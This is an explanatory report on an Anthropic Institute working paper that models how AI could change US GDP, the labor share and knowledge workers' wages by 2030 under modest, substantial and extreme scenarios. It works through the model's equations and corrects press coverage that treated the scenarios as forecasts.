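# Labor Share and Knowledge Workers' Wages in the Anthropic Institute's 2030 Scenarios

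## The paper and the terms it uses

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anton Korinek, Charles I. Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, is a working paper on how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect output, wages and employment in the United States between 2026 and 2030. The Anthropic Institute, a research body inside the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. Korinek and his colleagues built a mathematical model of the economy and ran it on three sets of assumptions about AI, which they label modest, substantial and extreme change.

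In all three cases, GDP (the value of everything the economy produces in a year) is higher than it would be without AI, but workers receive a smaller share of it. Average pay still rises, but most of the increase goes to people outside office and professional work. Compared with an economy without AI, knowledge workers' pay is barely higher under modest change, about the same under substantial change, and much lower under extreme change.

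The paper came out with an interactive scenario explorer and a survey. In the explorer, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, readers enter their own assumptions about AI and see the 2030 economy that the model derives from them. For the survey, the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI will match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how widely people will use it at work, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone or alongside a person, and how long someone who loses a job to AI will need to find one in a new occupation. They were not asked to forecast wages or GDP. The economic figures attached to the survey are the model's results based on their answers.

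### The publisher and the reviewers

Anthropic introduced the Institute on 11 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads it. Anthropic announced at the launch that Korinek was joining on leave from a chair in economics at the University of Virginia.

Anthropic makes its money by selling AI, chiefly the Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, cites spending data from the corporate-card firm Ramp that put the share of US businesses paying for Anthropic's products at 43.8 percent, ahead of OpenAI's 39.8 percent. This commercial interest is a reason to read the paper with some care, though it does not clearly favor one kind of forecast. Forecasts of enormous productivity gains help to sell AI, while forecasts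 of falling pay and high unemployment among office workers invite regulation and taxes. The paper states that the views in it are not necessarily Anthropic's. It also includes its equations and input values, so a sceptical reader can change an assumption and see how the result changes.

Anthropic names eighteen economists who commented on an early draft, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Emi Nakamura and Ben Moll. It did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, and at least one doubts the upper end of the range. In an essay that Nolan describes, Moll and the economist Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit GDP growth in the next decade, which the extreme scenario includes. The comments shaped the paper's findings about pay. Anthropic credits several reviewers with pointing out that AI may raise the return to capital, and several with pointing out that wages in the occupations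 AI affects most may diverge from wages elsewhere. The scenarios now include both points.

### Labor share, capital share and the wage

The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) computes it in *Estimating the US labor share* by dividing workers' compensation, including benefits, by the value of output over the same period. The rest of national income is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings and computing power. Korinek and colleagues set the labor share at 60 percent before AI, which leaves 40 percent for capital.

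Under the paper's assumed rental price and depreciation rate, about 17 of those 40 cents go to replacing worn-out equipment and buildings, and about 23 remain as the owners' net return. DiSalvo and York point out in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that the non-labor part of the actual US accounts also includes sales taxes, tariffs and corporate income taxes. The 60 percent labor share is a conventional value. The BLS series, which covers only the nonfarm business sector, stood at a record-low 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

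A simple piece of accounting ties the labor share to pay. If *w* is the average wage, *L* the number of people at work and *Y* total output, the labor share *s* is *wL*/*Y*. Rearranged, this gives

*w* = *s* × (*Y*/*L*),

so the wage equals the labor share times output per worker. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition:

change in ln *w* = change in ln(*Y*/*L*) + change in ln *s*.

For small changes, a change in logs is close to a percentage change. If output per worker rises by 3 percent and the labor share falls by 1 percent, from 60 percent to 59.4 percent, the wage rises by about 2 percent. The identity holds at every date and for any technology, and any two of its terms determine the third. Larger changes show how GDP can grow while wages do not. For example, AI could raise output per worker by a quarter, from $100,000 to $125,000, while the number of workers stays the same.

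| | Output per worker | Labor share | Wage | Capital income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | 60% | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| With AI, labor share unchanged | $125,000 | 60% | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| With AI, labor share down to 54% | $125,000 | 54% | $67,500 | $57,500 |
| With AI, labor share down to 48% | $125,000 | 48% | $60,000 | $65,000 |
| With AI, labor share down to 45% | $125,000 | 45% | $56,250 | $68,750 |

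If the economy becomes 25 percent richer while the labor share falls by a fifth, to 48 percent, the average worker earns the same as before, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The whole $25,000 gain goes to capital. If the share falls only to 54 percent, workers earn $7,500 more than before. A falling labor share therefore does not by itself show that pay has fallen. Pay falls only if the drop in the share outweighs the rise in output per worker.

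Comparisons of pay and productivity in real-world data need a correction, because statisticians adjust wages for inflation with consumer prices and output with a different price index, and the two indexes can rise at different rates. According to *Estimating the US labor share*, this difference accounted for nearly all of the gap between productivity growth and hourly pay growth from the early 1970s to about 2000, and the falling labor share contributed heavily only after 2000. The model has a single final good with one price, so it does not need this correction.

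### The no-AI path and the three scenarios

Most of the paper's results compare two imagined economies at the same date, one with AI and one without. The "no-AI path" is this report's name for the path of the economy without AI. On that path, better technology raises output per worker and the wage by 1.67 percent a year and the labor force grows by 0.33 percent a year, so GDP grows by 2 percent a year. The labor share stays at 60 percent.

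The wage on the no-AI path rises by about 6 percent after inflation between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, the date of the paper's main figures, so pay below that path is not necessarily a pay cut. A group whose pay is "2 percent below the no-AI path" in 2030 has still had a raise of nearly 4 percent after inflation since mid-2026.

Korinek and colleagues express GDP, wages, total labor income and the capital stock as percentage differences from their levels in the economy without AI. They give the labor share, GDP growth and unemployment as plain levels, which can be compared with 60, 2 and 3.8 percent in the economy without AI. They report the number of employed knowledge workers as a change since mid-2026.

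A scenario here is a set of assumed paths for AI and a few features of the labor market, together with the economy that the model computes from them. It describes what would happen to wages and output if AI became as capable, and firms adopted it as fast, as assumed. The authors attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and write that none of them can yet be ruled out. All three start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The substantial scenario lies between the other two, but the paper does not present it as the authors' best guess.

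Individual members of the team have said a little more. Clark expects the technology to improve very fast but enter the economy more slowly than people assume, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the…* (2026). Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are moving.

### Two groups of workers

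The model divides all workers into two groups, those whose tasks AI directly affects and those whose tasks it doesn't. The paper calls the first group "cognitive occupations", while the scenario explorer calls them "knowledge workers".

| Group | Share of US employment, 2025 | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers | 62.4% | Management; business and finance; computing and mathematics; architecture and engineering; science; community and social service; law; education and libraries; arts, entertainment, sports and media; healthcare practitioners and technicians; sales; office and administrative support |
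| All other workers | 37.6% | Healthcare support; protective service; food preparation and serving; cleaning and grounds maintenance; personal care; farming, fishing and forestry; construction and extraction; installation, maintenance and repair; production; transportation and moving of materials |

"Knowledge worker" covers many more jobs here than in everyday speech. It includes the official categories of sales, which covers cashiers, and healthcare practitioners, which covers surgeons and registered nurses. The explorer is not quite consistent with this, because it names nursing as a less exposed job that a displaced programmer might move to, although the paper's classification puts registered nurses in the exposed group.

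In the model, everyone within a group earns the same wage, and the two groups earn the same wage before AI. Knowledge workers' pay is therefore a single figure that covers surgeons, programmers and cashiers, and it cannot show which of these occupations gains or loses.

### Automation, augmentation and the five AI inputs

In the model, a job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic gives the example of a nurse, some of whose tasks, such as bathing a patient, AI cannot do. Augmentation means that a worker still performs a task but becomes more productive at it, as when AI helps the nurse draft discharge instructions. Automation means that AI performs the task by itself and the payment for it goes to the owners of capital, as when AI charts a patient's vital signs. New tasks can also appear, such as checking how well an AI system has sorted incoming patients by urgency.

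Korinek and colleagues apply the distinction to single performances of a task, which they call task instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one contract is an instance of it. AI spreads instance by instance, since one firm may review a contract with AI while another reviews a similar one without it.

Five inputs describe AI in each scenario. The values below are those of the substantial scenario at the start of 2030.

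- Tasks AI can affect (*m*): 30 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by the wages they earned before AI. All of them are in knowledge work, of which they make up almost half.
- How widely people use it on them (*d*): 40 percent of the instances of those tasks. Multiplied by the 30 percent, this means that AI takes part in 12 percent of all the task instances that people performed before AI.
- Gain per use (*a*): 0.45 in logs, which lowers the cost of each instance by about 36 percent.
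- Automation share (*ψ*): 75 percent. AI performs three quarters of these instances outright and helps a worker with the remaining quarter.
- Reinstatement ratio (*ρ*): 0.25. For every four units of work that AI automates, one unit of new work for people appears.

Suppose contract review is one of the affected tasks, and people used to do 100 reviews. AI now takes part in 40 of them, completing 30 alone and helping a lawyer with 10, and new human work equivalent to 7.5 reviews is created. People now do 60 reviews without AI, 10 with it, and the new work, for a total equivalent to 77.5 reviews. This example counts tasks, not hours or jobs, and ignores any change in how many reviews clients want once the price falls.

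The product of *m*, *d* and *a* determines how much AI raises productivity. The automation share is not part of that product, because the model assumes that an instance becomes cheaper by the same amount whether AI performs it alone or assists a worker. The automation share and the reinstatement ratio together determine how much of the wage bill, the total paid to workers, passes to capital. Each scenario also sets how hard it is for displaced knowledge workers to get jobs in the other group and how quickly employers there advertise openings. These two assumptions mainly affect unemployment.

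## What the three scenarios give for 2030

The three scenarios differ in every AI input. By the start of 2030, AI is used in 4 percent of the economy's task instances under modest change, 12 percent under substantial change and 30 percent under extreme change. In the scenarios with more change, each use of AI also saves more, a larger share of use is automation, and less new work appears for people.

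| Input at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How widely people use it on them (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Task instances with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per use (*a*), in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share (*ψ*) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Reinstatement ratio (*ρ*) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
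| Share of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The search discount measures how effective a displaced knowledge worker is at finding a job in the other group of occupations, compared with someone who already belongs to that group. Korinek and colleagues estimate it at 0.17 for normal times, or about a sixth as effective. At 0.04, the worker is one twenty-fifth as effective. The last row has the opposite effect, because employers in growing occupations advertise jobs faster in the harsher scenarios.

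The inputs *m*, *d* and *a* are each 2.5 to 3 times as large under extreme change as under modest change. But the productivity gain depends on their product, which is 20 times as large (0.24 against 0.012), so moderately bolder assumptions about each input lead to a very different economy.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
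| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge workers' wage, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| All other workers' wage, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Net return to capital, per year | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
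| Labor income, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Knowledge workers' jobs, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |

Under modest change, AI adds about ten months of ordinary growth over four years, and the labor market barely changes. Under substantial change, the economy grows by 5.4 percent in the year to 2030, compared with 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The scenario explorer describes this as twice the normal rate, but it is about 2.7 times the 2 percent growth in the no-AI path. Unemployment in this scenario rises by less than a percentage point.

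In the extreme scenario, growth and unemployment are both higher than in any postwar year in the United States. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, compared with annual peaks of just under 10 percent after the global financial crisis and about 8 percent in the Covid-19 recession. The growth figure of 15.4 percent covers only the last twelve months before 2030, when growth is still speeding up. From mid-2026 to 2030, GDP rises by about 40 percent, or roughly 10 percent a year. The 15.4 percent is also a change in logs, equivalent to an ordinary increase of 16.6 percent. Moll and Imas happen to use the same rate in their essay against such predictions. Nolan reports that they point out it would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years.

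In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent above the no-AI path, but total labor income is only 0.5 percent above it. The average wage covers only people with jobs, and about 8.4 percent fewer people are working because unemployment is 11.9 percent instead of 3.8 percent. The higher pay of those with jobs slightly more than offsets the lost employment (1.097 × 0.916 ≈ 1.005).

### What "flat" wages means

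In the model's substantial scenario, a lawyer or an office clerk earns more in 2030 than in 2026. Anthropic writes in the explorer that knowledge workers' wages "don't rise" in this scenario and are "essentially flat", but that is in comparison with "the same economy without AI", where pay is also growing. The explorer's wage chart shows pay as a percentage above that baseline.

Wages on the no-AI path rise by about 6.0 percent after inflation between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Knowledge workers' pay in the substantial scenario ends 0.3 percent below that path, so it stands at

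1.060 × 0.997 = 1.057

times its mid-2026 level. This is a real raise of 5.7 percent, or about 1.6 percent a year. AI has cost these workers roughly a tenth of a percentage point of pay growth a year. "Flat" is an accurate description of AI's effect on their pay and a misleading one of the pay itself.

The same calculation converts every wage result into a change since mid-2026. It assumes that wages in mid-2026 are still on the no-AI path, which is nearly true in the model because AI takes part in only 1.4 percent of task instances at that point.

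| Real wage, change from mid-2026 to 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers | +6.0% | +6.4% | +5.7% | −6.2% |
| All other workers | +6.0% | +7.2% | +12.3% | +41.6% |
| Average of everyone in work | +6.0% | +6.8% | +8.2% | +16.3% |

The table shows only one pay cut, for knowledge workers in the extreme scenario. Their pay is 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, on which pay rises 6 percent from mid-2026, so their real pay falls by about 6 percent (1.060 × 0.885 = 0.938). Korinek and colleagues call it "slightly lower" than in mid-2026. The explorer's statement that these wages "fall by more than 10%" is again relative to the economy without AI.

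An accountant and an electrician who each earn $60,000 in mid-2026 would both earn about $63,600 in 2030 without AI, in mid-2026 dollars. In the substantial scenario, the accountant would earn $63,400 and the electrician $67,400. In the extreme scenario, the accountant would earn $56,300 and the electrician $85,000. The accountant's pay in the extreme scenario is $3,700 lower than in 2026 and $7,300 lower than it would be in 2030 without AI.

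The model has no inflation, but people see their pay in current dollars. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, they would be about 7 percent higher by 2030. With that inflation, the accountant's paycheck in the extreme scenario would be almost the same in dollars as in mid-2026, so a flat paycheck fits that scenario. In the substantial scenario, the paycheck would grow by about 13 percent.

Several press accounts omit or misstate the baseline. Nolan writes that knowledge workers' wages "stall" in the substantial scenario, without saying compared with what. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* correctly compares the economy's 32.4 percent gain with an economy without AI, but then reports that knowledge workers' wages "fall more than 10%" as if this were a cut from today's pay. The cut from today's pay is closer to 6 percent.

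These wages, like the average wage, cover only people with jobs. In the extreme scenario, knowledge work also has 21.5 percent fewer jobs than in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues therefore also report the group's wage bill, which counts the unemployed at zero. It is 31 percent below the no-AI path in the extreme scenario. In the substantial scenario it is 4.6 percent below, although the wage is down by only 0.3 percent. Most of that loss comes from people leaving knowledge work, and many of them find jobs in the other group at higher pay.

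### How much of the extra GDP reaches workers

Labor's share of AI's addition to GDP can be calculated from the income rows of the results table. If GDP on the no-AI path is 100, labor receives 60 and capital 40, and each grows by the percentage in its row.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra labor income | 60 × 0.006 = 0.36 | 60 × 0.014 = 0.84 | 60 × 0.005 = 0.30 |
| Extra capital income | 40 × 0.031 = 1.24 | 40 × 0.189 = 7.56 | 40 × 0.814 = 32.56 |
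| Total | 1.60 | 8.40 | 32.86 |
| Labor's fraction of the total | about 22% | 10% | 1% |

Without AI, workers receive 60 cents of each additional dollar of GDP. Of each dollar that AI adds, they receive 22 cents under modest change, 10 cents under substantial change and 1 cent under extreme change, because automation moves payment for tasks from workers to the owners of capital. In the modest scenario, more than three quarters of the gain from AI goes to capital, but the gain is so small that the labor share falls only to 59.4 percent, a change that would be hard to notice in real data.

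According to figures that Axios charted from Anthropic's data, GDP in January 2030 would be $33.56 trillion without AI and $44.44 trillion in the extreme scenario, at 2025 prices. Workers as a whole would receive about $0.1 trillion of the extra $10.9 trillion. In the substantial scenario, GDP would be only $2.8 trillion higher than without AI, but workers would receive almost $0.3 trillion of the increase. Their total income would therefore be highest in the substantial scenario, although GDP would be about $8 trillion higher in the extreme one.

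The fractions are approximate. The paper rounds its percentages to one decimal place, so the true figure for the modest scenario could be between about 21 and 24 percent. In the extreme scenario, the two income gains add up to 32.9, slightly more than the 32.4 by which GDP rises. The model allows a gap of up to half a percent of GDP between what knowledge workers earn and what they add to output, which may explain the difference. Calculating labor income from the labor share instead (0.452 × 132.4 = 59.8) gives workers slightly less than the 60 they receive on the no-AI path. The difference between labor getting 1 percent of the gain and getting none is within the model's margin, and Korinek and colleagues say that all of the increase goes to capital.

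Owners cannot spend all of the extra capital income, because part of it pays for replacing worn-out equipment. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than on the no-AI path in the substantial scenario and 56.3 percent larger in the extreme one. At the paper's depreciation rate of 5 percent a year, replacement costs rise by 2.4 in the substantial scenario and 9.8 in the extreme one, on a scale where no-AI GDP is 100. After subtracting these increases, labor's fraction of the gain is about 30 percent in the modest scenario, 14 percent in the substantial one and still 1 percent in the extreme one.

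As with wages, the result depends on the baseline. The 22, 10 and 1 percent are labor's shares of the GDP that AI adds. Ordinary growth continues in all three scenarios, and workers receive their usual 60 percent of it. Labor's share of both kinds of growth together, between mid-2026 and 2030, is about 53 percent in the modest scenario, 33 percent in the substantial and 11 percent in the extreme.

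In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls by 3.9 points, from 60 to 56.1 percent, in about four years. Korinek and colleagues describe this as only slightly less than the whole decline in the US labor share over the four decades after 1980, so the share would be falling nearly ten times as fast. Their source for the historical decline, a 2014 article by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, cannot cover the end of that period, and the size of the decline depends on which official series one uses. The comparison is still good enough to show the order of magnitude. At the historical pace, the modest scenario's fall of 0.6 points would take about six years, and the extreme scenario's fall of 14.8 points would take well over a century.

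### When the scenarios separate

"Almost all" of the divergence comes after 2027, as Korinek and colleagues put it, because of the shape of the paths they assume. In mid-2026, AI in all three scenarios can affect 14 percent of tasks and is used in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. Both percentages then follow logistic curves, which rise slowly at first and then steepen. Economists often use these S-shaped curves to model the spread of a technology. The gain per use follows a straight line.

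The paper's formula for these curves gives AI's part in the economy at any date in between.

| Task instances with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

The modest and extreme scenarios are 5 percentage points apart at the start of 2028 and 26 points apart two years later. By this measure, about four fifths of the divergence comes after 2027, so saying that "almost all" of it does is a little strong, at least for the use of AI. By the start of 2028, the extreme scenario already has more than five times as many task instances involving AI as in mid-2026.

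For most of the next year, wage and GDP figures will do little to show which path the economy is on. The modest and substantial scenarios are especially hard to tell apart early, because their levels of AI use differ by less than 2 points at the start of 2028. Axios adds that unrelated economic shocks could hide the first signs. In the model, the labor share and knowledge workers' pay respond to the spread of AI, so direct measures of what AI can do and how often people use it should distinguish the scenarios sooner.

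### Scenarios reported as forecasts

Much of the press coverage treated these results as predictions. The News International's *Anthropic’s new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy* (2026) does so in its title. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* calls the paper an "economic outlook" and describes the company as projecting that AI could squeeze knowledge workers' jobs and wages, though it later describes the numbers as modelled possibilities. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) is tagged "Economic forecast" and takes its headline from the extreme scenario alone, though its summary mentions that the mildest scenario involves barely perceptible change.

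Korinek and colleagues do not estimate how likely their inputs are, so the scenarios are not forecasts, and a reader cannot average the three to get an expected result. The 15 percent growth and the 17.9 percent unemployment among knowledge workers follow if, by 2030, AI can affect half of all tasks, people use it on 60 percent of them, 90 percent of that use is automation, no new tasks appear and displaced workers find it unusually hard to change occupation. Peter McCrory, a co-author of the paper, told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined" and that part of their value lies in planning for them.

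The economists who reviewed the draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. According to Anthropic, some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

Some accounts also confused what AI can do in a scenario with what it does. Open Magazine reports that AI performs half of all knowledge work by 2030 in the substantial scenario. In that scenario, AI can affect about half of knowledge work (knowledge work makes up 62.4 percent of all tasks, and AI can affect 30 percentage points of that). It takes part in only about a fifth, because people use it in 40 percent of the instances of those tasks. Tom's Guide correctly explains that people still do most knowledge work.

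In the paper's numbers for the extreme scenario, AI can affect 80 percent of knowledge work in 2030 but performs only about 43 percent of it on its own. People still do the rest, mostly without AI. The explorer's wording makes it easy to overestimate how much AI does on its own, because it describes AI as more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks and as doing "nearly all of them autonomously". Nolan, Open Magazine and Tom's Guide repeat the point in similar words.

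The News International's statement that nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI does not match the unemployment rate in any of the three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues do get 13.9 percent when they rerun the extreme scenario with knowledge workers' wages adjusting more slowly. The figure is also close to the share of all workers who have left knowledge work in the main version of that scenario, which is about 13 percent (21.5 percent of knowledge workers, who make up about 62 percent of all workers). Some of them have found work in other occupations by 2030, so overall unemployment is 11.9 percent, about 8 points above its normal level.

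## How automation moves income from workers to owners of capital

In the substantial scenario, GDP in 2030 is 8.3 percent above the no-AI path, but the average wage is only 2.1 percent above it. The model produces this gap in two ways. When AI takes over a task, the payment for that task goes to the owners of capital instead of to a worker. Automation also makes firms want more machines, buildings and computing power than investors can quickly supply. This raises the price of renting capital, so its owners collect part of a gain that would otherwise have raised wages. The takeover of tasks explains most of the fall in the labor share, while the shortage of capital explains most of the shortfall in wage growth.

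### Tasks and what they cost

Korinek and colleagues treat the economy's output as the combined result of a very large number of task instances. In their formula,

*Y* = [ Σ *ω*^(1/*σ*) × *y*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) ]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)),

*y* is the quantity of one task instance, *ω* is the share of total spending that went to it before AI, and the sum runs over all instances. The elasticity across tasks, *σ*, measures how readily the economy replaces one task with another. At the paper's value of 0.5, which lies toward the lower end of published estimates, the formula simplifies to

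1/*Y* = Σ *ω*²/*y*.

If the quantity of any one task falls toward zero, its term grows without limit and output collapses. An unlimited supply of one task, however, removes only that task's term. If tasks that make up 5 percent of spending became free and unlimited while the quantity of everything else stayed the same, output would rise by only about 5 percent. Economists call the remaining tasks "weak links".

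An elasticity of 0.5 also means that total spending on a task falls when its price falls. If the price drops by 10 percent, customers buy about 5 percent more of the task, so they spend about 5 percent less on it in total. Suppose a contract review costs $100 and AI lowers the price to $64. Clients then order about 125 reviews for every 100 they used to order, and their spending on reviews falls from $10,000 to about $8,000.

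Either a worker or capital can perform an instance of a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A worker's cost is the wage divided by the worker's productivity at the task. Capital's cost is its rental price, *r*, divided by its productivity. The rental price is the yearly cost of using a dollar's worth of equipment. Without AI it is 11.5 cents, of which 5 cents cover depreciation and 6.5 cents are the owner's net return.

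In the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI makes capital productive enough to perform an automated instance for 36 percent less than a worker would charge (a gain *a* of 0.45 in logs). Firms would return automated work to people only if the rental price of capital rose enough relative to the wage to outweigh this saving. It rises by less than 3 percent relative to the wage, so firms keep the work automated.

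Markets in the model are competitive, so firms charge what a task costs them. Savings from AI therefore lower prices rather than staying with the firms that use it, so people can buy more with their wages and their income from capital.

### How the gain is divided between wages and capital

All revenue in the model goes either to workers or to owners of capital. If AI cuts the cost of producing a unit of output, the wage and the rental price must rise between them until total cost again equals the price. Korinek and colleagues express this as

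0.6 × Δ ln *w* + 0.4 × Δ ln *r* ≈ 0.6 × *mda*.

Δ is the difference from the no-AI path, and the weights 0.6 and 0.4 are the shares of labor and capital in income before AI. The right-hand side is the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. In the substantial scenario, AI takes part in 12 percent of the tasks that workers used to perform and lowers the log cost of each by 0.45. Workers' tasks accounted for 60 percent of output, so the TFP gain is 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6, or about 3.2 percent.

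The sign ≈ marks a first-order approximation, which ignores interactions between changes and is accurate when the changes are small. Korinek and colleagues use these approximations to explain the model and exact equations to compute their published results.

The automation share does not affect the size of the gain to be divided. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, derive the same division between wages and the return to capital, and they show that it holds for any technology in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale. Solving the equation for the wage, with *s* for the labor share before AI, gives

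Δ ln *w* ≈ *mda* − [(1 − *s*)/*s*] × Δ ln *r*.

With a labor share of 60 percent, the fraction in brackets is two thirds, so every 1 percent rise in the rental price lowers the wage by about two thirds of a percent. If the rental price did not change, the wage in the substantial scenario would rise by the full 5.4 percent. The number of tasks that AI takes from workers affects the average wage only by raising the demand for capital, which raises the rental price.

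### Why capital becomes more expensive

In many textbook models, the rental price of capital returns to its old level in the long run because savers finance new machines until the extra return disappears. Moll and colleagues instead model families that build up wealth over time but sometimes lose or spend all of it, for example when an heir consumes an inheritance. Because families keep starting again from nothing, the economy can hold more capital only if savers accumulate faster, which they do only if capital earns a higher return.

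Korinek and colleagues summarize this in one number, the capital supply elasticity *ε*. They set it at 3, half of Moll and colleagues' long-run value, so a 1 percent rise in the rental price brings forth 3 percent more capital. Put in terms of the owner's return, an increase of one percentage point raises the capital stock by about 26 percent. The change in the rental price is then

Δ ln *r* ≈ { *mda* + [(1 − *ρ*) − (1 − *σ*)*a*] × *ψmd*/(1 − *s*) } / (*ε* + *σ*/*s*).

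The expression in curly brackets is the extra capital that firms would want if the rental price stayed the same. The first term is *mda*, because an economy that produces 5.4 percent more needs 5.4 percent more capital. The rest is the capital needed for automated tasks. AI automates *ψmd*, or 9 percent, of the tasks that people used to perform. New human tasks (*ρ*) and the fall in spending on tasks that have become cheaper, (1 − *σ*)*a*, both reduce the capital needed. In the substantial scenario, automated tasks require another 11.8 percent, for a total increase of 17.2 percent.

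Each 1 percent rise in the rental price closes this gap by about 3.83 points, because investors supply 3 percent more capital and firms demand about 0.83 percent less. The rental price must therefore rise by 17.2/3.83, or about 4.5 percent. This reduces the wage gain by two thirds as much, or 3.0 points, from 5.4 percent to 2.4 percent.

In the exact equations, the rental price of capital rises 4.6 percent and the wage rises 1.9 percent. The published wage increase of 2.1 percent comes from the full model, which adds unemployment and a separate wage for each group of workers. The net return on capital rises from 6.5 to 7.0 percent a year, so a person with $100,000 of capital earns $7,000 a year instead of $6,500. Across all the capital in the economy, that small increase absorbs more than half of the potential wage gain.

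If AI assisted workers in the same 12 percent of instances, with the same saving on each, but automated nothing, demand for capital would still rise because a richer economy uses more of it. But the rental price of capital would rise by only about 1.3 percent. The average wage would be about 4 percent above the no-AI path, and the labor share would fall only to 59.7 percent. Automation itself therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the rise in the rental price.

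### Three effects on the labor share

The corresponding approximation for the labor share has three terms:

Δ ln *s* ≈ −(1 − *ρ*)*ψmd* + (1 − *σ*)*ψmda* − (1 − *σ*) × [(1 − *s*)/*s*] × Δ ln *r*.

The term −(1 − *ρ*)*ψmd* represents the net transfer of tasks from workers to AI. When AI takes over a contract review from a lawyer, the lawyer's entire fee for that review disappears from labor income, whether the software is 1 percent or 90 percent cheaper. In the substantial scenario, AI automates 9 percent of workers' tasks, and new tasks offset a quarter of that loss. The net transfer lowers the labor share by 6.75 percent, or about 4 percentage points.

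The positive term, (1 − *σ*)*ψmda*, reflects the rising relative price of the work that people still do. At an unchanged rental price, the wage rises by 5.4 percent. Augmentation makes some human work cheaper, which offsets 1.35 percentage points of that increase, so the remaining human tasks become about 4 percent more expensive on average. Because the economy cannot easily do without these tasks, spending on them rises by half as much, which adds about 2 percent back to the labor share.

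The last term comes from the higher rental price of capital, which raises the cost of tasks that machines perform, including those they performed before AI. Their use falls by less than their price rises, so they take up a larger share of total spending. In the substantial scenario, this lowers the labor share by 1.5 percent.

| Effect on the labor share, in logs × 100 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
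|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks transferred to capital, net of new tasks | −1.00 | −6.75 | −27.00 |
| Remaining human tasks become more expensive | +0.30 | +2.03 | +10.80 |
| Capital becomes more expensive | −0.26 | −1.50 | −5.61 |
| Sum | −0.96 | −6.22 | −21.81 |
| Labor share implied by the sum | 59.4% | 56.4% | 48.2% |
| Labor share in the full model | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The approximation works well for the modest and substantial scenarios. In the extreme scenario it misses about a fifth of the fall, because AI has automated 27 percent of workers' tasks by then and the interactions the approximation leaves out are large.

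The same approximation can also mislead about very capable AI. In the exact equations, automation without new tasks always lowers the labor share, because spending on an automated task can become small but never negative. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) reaches the same conclusion for an industry, whatever the elasticity across tasks. But with no new tasks, *σ* at 0.5 and an unchanged rental price, the approximation implies that the labor share would rise if the gain *a* exceeded 2, because spending on automated tasks would shrink so much.

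New tasks can reverse this result. With the modest scenario's reinstatement ratio of 0.5 and an unchanged rental price, the labor share stays constant in the exact equations if each automated instance costs 75 percent less than before. Spending on those instances then falls by half, and new human work makes up for the other half. The modest scenario assumes a saving of only 26 percent, so the labor share falls.

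Cheaper machines can also support the labor share when they do tasks that were automated long ago. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that capital's productivity at the task level has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, that progress reduces the share of spending that goes to machines. The Anthropic model leaves out further progress on tasks that capital performed before 2024. Korinek and colleagues, who include Jones, acknowledge that such progress could support the labor share, so the model may overstate the fall.

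### Separating task transfer from scarce capital

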